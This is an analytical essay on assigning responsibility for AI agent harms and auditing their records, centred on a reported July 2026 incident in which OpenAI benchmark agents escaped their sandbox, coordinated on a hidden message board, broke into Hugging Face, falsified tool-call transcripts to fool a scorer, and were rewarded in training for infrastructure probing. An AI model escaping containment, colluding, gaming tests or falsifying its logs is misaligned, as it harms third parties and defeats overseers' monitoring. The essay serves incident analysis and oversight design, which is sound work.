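The foreseeability requirement looks like the weakest part because it treats a share of blame and a probability as the same kind of quantity. If a contractor working alone knowingly takes a 10% risk of starting a fire, and the building burns down, the requirement caps his responsibility at 10%, and nobody else can take the remaining 90%. The four requirements therefore conflict even with one person and no AI, which suggests that the problem lies in the requirements. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that an acceptable division exists below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

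Strangely, the formula would also make responsibility easier to assign as more people and agents join the loop. The threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, because each extra member can absorb another share. The usual complaint about large organisations is that responsibility is harder to assign with more people involved.

The proof also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. This excludes by definition the administrator who gave the email agent access to every customer's records and the managers who decided to deploy it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces outcomes that no outsider can affect, but their argument seems to fail if an outsider's output feeds into the loop, which their model allows. AI agents inside the loop, however, can be assigned shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, the loop consists of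 one physician and two AI models, so a division could meet all four requirements and still give most of the responsibility to software, which can't be fined or dismissed.

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest ways to avoid the impossibility. An organisation can reduce the agents' autonomy or break up the loops. It can also assign responsibility to a group, which removes the impossibility if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire harm, is a precedent for holding parties responsible together.

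A log read after the event can't change what anyone could foresee at the time. If a rule bases blame on what people could foresee, a better record may only show more clearly how little each person could foresee, without giving the auditor anyone to blame.

### Deciding in advance who answers

The opposing view is that people can assign responsibility by role beforehand, rather than having to discover it after the event. The philosophical debate goes back to Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that learn open a "responsibility gap" because nobody can predict what they will do. Königs (2022) questions whether such gaps are a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga group him with those who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) proposes a forward-looking responsibility, concerned with putting things right. The EU's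 AI Act similarly gives duties to "providers" and "deployers" in advance.

On this view, the company answers to the recipient of the email because it operates the agent, and nobody has to calculate shares of responsibility first. The company can assign roles internally in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine suggests one owner for agents' identities, another for their permissions, a platform team to enforce the limits and a security team for the logs.

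Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that an organisation can always meet the completeness requirement by naming a human overseer, but that blaming this person is arbitrary if they had no influence on the outcome. This objection is serious, because an employee who has to approve 200 drafts a day can be named as the overseer and still may have little influence over what the agent does. The answer is probably to give the overseer real powers, such as narrowing the agent's permissions or switching it off, and enough time to use them. An auditor can check some of this from the record, for instance by comparing how many drafts the employee approved in an hour with how long the drafts take to read.

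The role-based view seems right to me about who answers to the customer. Like the strict liability rule discussed earlier, it needs little more than a reliable link from the harm to the operator, and it leaves the operator to recover its money from anyone else at fault. A contract can settle part of this in advance, for example by making the outside service responsible for any record it returns under the wrong name.

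## Reconstructing an incident: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The email run was a made-up example with eight policy-relevant steps. The best-documented real incident had many thousands, and three groups investigated it, each from a different set of records.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack software through one particular weakness. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied their software packages, and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran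 code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

No customer was using these agents, so the intrusion wasn't a failure of a deployed product. But Hugging Face was in much the same position as the recipient of the email. It knew what had happened on its own side, and somebody else held the records that would explain it.

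### What the victim could recover

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, knew how the attacker had got in and which credentials it had touched, and had concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. The company did not know whose system it was or which model powered it. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both suggestions were wrong.

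Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

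Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox they were using. Victims can't normally rely on an attacker leaving logs behind. The total of 17,600 includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. OpenAI's records show its agents reaching the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 26 hours before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline.

The two companies' timelines also differ in places. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the first root-level command (one with full control of the machine) that Hugging Face recovered for an outside sandbox ran at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access to a rented sandbox outside its network to 11:34 that day. If both times refer to the same sandbox, they are about seven and a half hours apart, and Hugging Face's may be more accurate because it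 had the machine's logs.

Hugging Face also had to correct its description of how long the incident lasted. Dubach explains that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half. The shorter period is the relevant one for assessing customers' exposure.

### What the operator had already seen

OpenAI's records went back much further. Its report lists several times when staff or monitoring tools detected part of the problem before anyone connected it to Hugging Face.

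| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were also using the package server to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
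| 5 July | After an outage, evidence that someone had administrator-level control of the package server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Stopped the tests and investigated |

The agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the earlier board or understand its significance. It accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The evidence existed by 27 June, but the people who had it treated it as a problem with one test run, and more logging would have done little to change that.

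The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nothing in the report suggests that the intrusion set off an alarm at OpenAI while it was happening. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems afterwards, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to discover the intrusion.

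OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it was responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials while going through files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison's (2026) favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that were already cancelled.

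Each company therefore had half of the evidence for the link. Hugging Face's half included a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but neither company has said when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there recognised it. If the companies had shared and compared a list of stolen credentials a few days earlier, they would probably have established the link sooner.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time of the breach, its monitoring of reasoning text focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI tuned the system after the event, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

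### Evidence about causes that only the operator had

Some of the best evidence about why the agents misbehaved comes from data that neither Hugging Face nor an outsider could have collected. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model in OpenAI's tests has solved 198 of them (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation that agents looked for other routes when the intended one didn't work.

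OpenAI also reviewed the training of the main model involved, a research model it trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over part of one training run, and that some earned a reward. In one example, an agent had to give a social media post a specific time, which the interface didn't allow. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received credit for the task.

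OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products. These experiments used the method of changing an input and rerunning the agent, but they changed the prompt and harness together, so they can't show which made the difference. They do suggest that the set-up of the tests mattered a great deal, as well as the model.

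### Six days inside OpenAI

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, carried out the third investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

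They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. Of 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A search found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none of them did.

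Hugging Face knew that many agents were involved, having described "a swarm" in its first disclosure, but it couldn't see how they were organised. The agents specialised and assigned each other work. Those that had little time left were recruited to run risky experiments for the benefit of the rest. A sandbox's log shows the resulting commands but not which agent had asked for them.

The largest turning point in the incident is still unexplained. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the stoppage.

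### Three accounts of the motive

In a passage of its later timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI's report gives broadly the same motive, describing the attack as a search for answers.

The reasoning text and the messages led Wijk and colleagues to a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal one. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a scoring system would read their transcripts and reject an answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI's version of the test never checked transcripts,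 so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

An auditor could not have found this false belief in a list of 17,600 commands, because the commands for stealing solutions and for stealing information about a scorer would look much the same.

The accounts are partly compatible, since 700 agents can have more than one aim, and some did download private benchmark files. The explanation based on the scorer seems better supported to me for the agents that coordinated the work. They stated the same purpose in their reasoning text and in their messages to each other, and then acted on it. The messages and actions matter because reasoning text can leave out what drove a model, as the hint tests showed. A company that fixed only the exposed solutions would not be fixing the main problem.

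### How they measured what was missing

The transcripts alone couldn't show how much of the agents' activity was missing from them. But the action that wrote each message on the board should have been in some agent's transcript, so Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action behind each one.

They found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. For another six they could identify the agent but not the action, usually because that part of the transcript was missing. They couldn't trace the last one. From this they estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. "Well over" is slightly generous, because one complete miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true share of about 95%. The method is very good, but it gives no information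 about agents that never posted.

The same test had given a much worse result earlier. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and traced 25%. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these.

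Their conclusions changed each time the data improved:

| Visit | Main evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time and reconstructed times | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack's activity was missing |
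| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, the large joint projects, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

Until the third visit, they had even mistaken the name of one of the main organisers for the name of a project phase. Any incident report based on records that the operator selected may contain similar mistakes.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example when it asked the computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in groups,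 so the errors are probably larger where known times are sparse. The estimates are good enough to establish which day something happened, but not whether an approval came a few seconds before or after an action. A harness could have recorded the times with almost no overhead.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they tried to change what the transcripts would show. At least 96 of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, roughly 7%, contain tool calls that the agent successfully falsified, so the recorded command or result doesn't match what the machine did.

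All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, the transcript shows a command printing a different word from the one it should have printed. They saw no agent use the technique to hide a larger piece of work or succeed in changing an earlier part of its transcript. The stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The 7% figure is probably too low, because their automated search missed at least one agent that they knew had used the technique, and an earlier search for deception hadn't detected the practice at all. They accept that more skilful falsification might be designed not to show in a transcript.

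This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, published the same day, which says that none of the tampering with tool records OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues state just as clearly that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one behind those transcripts, or perhaps OpenAI's own review didn't find the same cases. Neither report resolves the discrepancy. It matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring, because a monitor that reads altered tool results can miss what an agent did.

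The falsification matters for audits in general because it took place in the machinery that reported the results, which the agents had gained control of. The harness wrote these transcripts, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend, but some entries were still false, and no hash chain or signature would have revealed this. The agents did not falsify their reasoning, so the investigators could use it to tell what the experiments were for. An auditor with only the tool calls would have had a few odd outputs and no explanation.

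The copy of the message board is open to a similar doubt. Agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages, though the investigators never saw one succeed. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster running the server, so nobody can completely rule out changes made in between. A copy taken when responders first noticed the unusual activity would have been better evidence.

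### Using a model to read the evidence

Wijk and colleagues could not have read all the transcripts themselves, since many run to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, and rated what they found. The investigators then read selected excerpts themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators had no time to read.

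The results needed a lot of checking. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

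A more awkward problem is that Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it did, and they worry that reading about agents working together against the rules might have encouraged it to do the same. They may have had little choice but to use Sol, given how sensitive the transcripts were and how fast they had to work. But running a second model from another developer on even a small sample would have given some idea of how much the choice of model mattered.

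Hugging Face used an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, after first trying leading commercial models. Their safety filters had blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so Hugging Face could run it on its own servers and keep the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours, when it would normally take days, but doesn't report how often the model was wrong, which limits the comparison with Sol. OpenAI's investigators ran into the same filters, but the company could switch them off. Since a victim can't do that, it needs to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

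Tasks are safer to give to a model when a person can easily check the results. When an analysis agent claimed to have found the action behind a message, a person could check that place in the transcript. Checking its claim that agents "rarely" tried to deceive humans would have meant reading everything again. LEDGER, a method proposed in August 2026 for linking claims to the evidence in long traces, is useful because it shows people where to check. Such links make invented findings much easier to catch, but they don't reveal what the model overlooked, and a link to a falsified tool call would look like good support.

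### Was the investigation independent?

There are good reasons to doubt it. OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded the subjects on which a company has most to lose: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security breach was, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred.

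The investigators took no fee, only the computing credits. They write that they also wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure is admirable, but the pressure is still a reason for caution because readers can't tell which judgement calls it affected.

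On the other hand, almost everything known publicly about the agents' reasoning comes from this investigation or from OpenAI. As far as is known, no law forced OpenAI to hand over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and it twice invited the investigators back with better data. The report is also not especially flattering to OpenAI. It differs from OpenAI's account of the motive and contradicts, or at least complicates, its statement about tampering. It also lists its own weaknesses at length. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is more useful than silence about redactions, but readers have to take it on trust.

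The third visit is the best argument for both sides. Without it, we probably wouldn't have the finding about falsified transcripts. But the investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI chose to go ahead with the data they already had because collecting more would take substantial time. It changed course after the second draft showed how much was missing. If OpenAI had published that draft, the most important finding for anyone who audits agents would have been absent, and no one outside OpenAI could have demanded it.

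I think the report deserves a good deal of trust on the questions it covers, mainly because the investigators tested whether their data was complete instead of assuming it was. It offers no reassurance about the questions they were not allowed to investigate.

### What a full investigation would need

METR had already published a proposal for investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely match questions in that proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. Three of the proposal's topics were not among the seven questions: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done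 something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

Those three are the questions that address root causes. OpenAI's report partly answers the last with evidence that training rewarded some infrastructure probing, but only OpenAI has seen that evidence. Answering the second would require running the model again in new situations. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and told them that its own researchers had no access either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it prevents anyone from testing explanations on the model, so an operator should probably plan for controlled access by investigators when it decides how to contain a model.

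*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the instructions and data the agent meets, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstanding. This incident had all three: training that rewarded persistence and probing, a context that included possibly impossible tasks and a server that let agents find each other, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

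| Information | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 17,600 actions from a sandbox, with no account of the agents' reasoning | Its own logs, transcripts and preserved files | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, but no times for single actions; the message board |
| The system | Nothing, not even the model's name | Training records; the main model locked away | Some explanations from staff; could run Sol but not the main model |
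| The tools | Its own systems and the sandbox | The package server and network | What OpenAI provided on request |

The activity logs were the best evidence, but they had gaps. Access to the system was the weakest for everyone outside OpenAI. Hugging Face, which suffered the harm, had the least evidence of all three kinds, and could not have learned more if OpenAI had not made the connection and told it.

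OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, while both companies still had much of the evidence. Notice can take much longer. The Australian government was told on 10 September 2026 about access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier. A victim that keeps its access logs for 30 or 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries by then, and would have to rely on the operator's account of what the agent had done.

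## Who keeps the records and who may see them

Hugging Face needed OpenAI to explain the break-in because OpenAI had the transcripts. The records of an ordinary agent are also split among several parties, usually according to who runs which computer. If the company behind the email agent rents its model, at least four parties each hold part of the evidence.

| Party | What it holds | What it normally can't see |
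|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The full reasoning text and server state during the run, and sometimes a copy of the prompts and outputs | Who approved the email, and what the tools did outside the conversation |
| Operator | The harness's log, the prompts it sent, the approvals and the agent's memory | The full reasoning text and the state of the developer's servers |
| Tool providers | Their own logs of requests and replies | Why the agent made a request, and what it did with the reply |
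| Recipient | The email | Everything else |

The stranger whose address appeared in the email is worse off than the recipient, because she doesn't have the email and may never learn that the agent sent it.

### Reasoning the operator can store but not read

A company that pays to use Claude doesn't receive the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company can get a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, no text. Each block of reasoning also comes with a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text. The harness sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that he looked for the reasoning in session logs on his own machine and found a 600-character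 signature with no readable text.

OpenAI also encrypts the full reasoning, as in Codex, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that an agent's developer receives even the summary only on request. An operator that kept the default settings may therefore have no readable reasoning.

The operator may therefore have the only surviving copy of the reasoning while the model's developer has the only key. An investigator with power over both companies could in theory combine the two, though an old signature might not decrypt years later. Operators should probably save these blocks anyway, since they cost little to store. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in an ordinary answer is a poor substitute, because self-reports have the problems discussed earlier and Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse such requests.

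### Thirty days, or nothing

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API, an interface for building agents, also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default. An older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, describes automatic deletion within 30 days, so an auditor should ask which terms applied on the day of the run.

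Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six models for which the company requires at least 30 days of retention, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic added the latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google Cloud similarly logs all prompts and responses for other developers' models that it classes as "Advanced AI", and keeps them for up to 30 days.

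| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: stored responses | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI: saved conversations | Until someone deletes them |
| OpenAI: cached intermediate results for prompts | Up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic: most models | No conversation content by default |
| Anthropic: Covered Models | At least 30 days |
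| Anthropic: transcripts of agents it hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic: content its safety systems flagged | Up to 2 years |

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses after returning the answer. OpenAI enforces this even if the customer's software sends a request to store a response. Providers may still keep data to meet legal requirements, and Anthropic may also keep flagged content. The provider is therefore most likely to have a copy when its safety systems flagged the content, and they would probably not flag an email with the wrong customer's address in it.

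Suppose the agent sent the email on 3 March and the recipient complained on 14 April, 42 days later. OpenAI would normally have deleted its abuse-monitoring log by 2 April. A stored response might survive, because those are kept for at least 30 days, but under zero retention neither record would have existed. The auditor would depend on the company's own records. If the recipient complains sooner, the company should immediately export everything it can and ask its suppliers to do the same.

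Auditors need to request records from each supplier separately. OpenAI warns that data sent to third-party MCP servers is subject to those servers' retention policies. When a company rents a model through a cloud platform, the cloud provider may hold the prompts. For some models, AWS requires customers to let it retain data and share that data with the model's developer.

Small operators that never thought about logging may still have records if they use newer platforms. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of requests and responses that are private to the customer's project. Google turns these logs on by default for one of its interfaces, and for another in projects created from 26 October 2026. The project's owner can turn them off.

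### Moving the evidence to the customer

*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the two companies disagreed over whether a provider has to keep customers' data to detect misuse. Both accepted that some attacks are visible only across many requests. OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic considered 30 days of retention essential and expected customers to dislike it.

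Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. Anthropic planned a phased release from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until then.

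This is a sensible way to handle a bank's or hospital's real confidentiality problem, but it serves someone in a dispute with the bank less well. A copy held by the model's developer is an independent check on the operator's log. If the operator controls both copies, it can lose or alter both. The company could partly fix this by depositing hashes of the monitoring data with an outside party.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

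The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep an agent's logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

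Six months would have covered the 42 days in the example, but the email agent probably isn't a high-risk system. The category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. It would usually include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that answers customers' questions about deliveries.

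The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This could lead to disputes about agents, because their operators may replace the model every few months and it is unclear when a new model counts as a significant design change.

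Even when the duties apply, an auditor may not have enough evidence. Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, so another system's log could comply and still lack the approver's name. The article doesn't require hash chains or signatures. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If a recruitment company builds its agent on a rented model, it doesn't control the raw reasoning text, and the model's developer isn't necessarily the provider of the recruitment system. The Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and these could settle access to the missing records in advance.

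A national authority can demand the logs from a provider by making a reasoned request. Article 86 gives an affected person a weaker right. Someone refused a job partly because of a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The request might prompt the company to look through its logs, but it doesn't entitle the applicant to read them.

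### A reporting duty that may miss the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that a separate part of the Act, Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty begins when a model goes on the market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that was never put on the market.

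The gap may be narrower than this suggests, since a small minority of the agents ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. It would still be strange if the duty to report an intrusion depended on that minority. Article 55 also gives the victim no right to the evidence, because the report goes to a regulator. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would help victims who don't know whose agent harmed them, but traces can contain stolen credentials and customers' data. Requiring companies to give the relevant traces only to the victim and a regulator would avoid most of that problem.

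### When a court can demand the record

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives some injured people a way to get evidence themselves. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

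The defendant can rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to show damage and a causal link. But refusing to disclose its logs can now count against a developer.

The directive wouldn't help the recipient of the email much. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the text, rule out claims based only on privacy infringements or purely financial losses. An agent's deletion of someone's family photos could qualify, but the deletion of a company's production database, as in the Replit case, would not.

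It also applies mainly to manufacturers, including component makers. A company that built its own agent may count as a manufacturer, but a company that bought a finished agent usually won't. In that case, a business the claimant isn't suing could hold the harness's logs, and access would depend on national court rules.

A developer that erases its records after 30 days might truthfully reply that it has nothing to disclose, and a court might not treat this as a failure to disclose. Two other presumptions in the directive could still help the claimant. A court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, and the recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. A court must also make a presumption in the claimant's favour if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove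 and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

For high-risk agents, the logging route depends on the AI Act, and the postponement weakens it. For stand-alone systems, Article 12 starts to apply almost a year after the new liability rules. For systems embedded in products, the gap is nearly 20 months. A developer could therefore sell a high-risk agent with no logging function in early 2027 without breaking Article 12.

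### A full record is full of other people's data

The transcript needed to explain the email includes the customer's records and at least one stranger's address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to collect only the personal data it needs, to keep it no longer than necessary and, in many circumstances, to delete it when the person asks. Nian and colleagues class privacy as a constraint on audits, and in practice it determines which questions an auditor can answer.

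The law lets companies keep more records than they sometimes assume. Deletion rights don't apply where the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A complaint from the recipient gives the company a good reason to preserve that run, but the chance that someone might complain is a much weaker reason to keep every transcript forever. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that negotiations over them were continuing.

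A company can keep the evidence and reduce the exposure in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a hash and delete the text | A check on any copy that turns up later | The content, if no copy survives |
| Encrypt the text and delete the key later | The full text until then, and an intact hash chain afterwards | The content, permanently |
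| Keep the text and restrict who can read it | All the content | Most of the privacy benefit if someone misuses or steals the access |

Hashing works well for the email because the recipient still has it. The auditor can hash the recipient's copy and compare it with the hash in the log, provided the company recorded exactly what it had hashed. A mail program may have added headers or changed line breaks, and either would change the hash. The method fails for the customer records in the prompt if nobody else has a copy of the same version.

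A plain hash also does a poor job of hiding short, predictable values. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes to find the one that matches. Mixing in a secret key stops anyone without the key from doing this. The hash may still count as personal data while the company has the key, and nobody can check the hash after the company destroys the key.

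Deleting an old entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the chain covers the encrypted text, the company can instead destroy the entry's key, which makes the entry unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Copies in backups become unreadable too, as long as no copy of the key survives. But an operator could destroy a key because an investigator is about to ask for it. The company should therefore log each key deletion, require a second person to agree to it, and suspend routine deletion for any run in dispute.

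The email is a difficult case because one entry contains two people's data. If the whole entry has a single key, deleting the customer's records at her request would also destroy the evidence that the company disclosed the stranger's address. Giving each field its own key would avoid this, but free text about two people is hard to divide cleanly.

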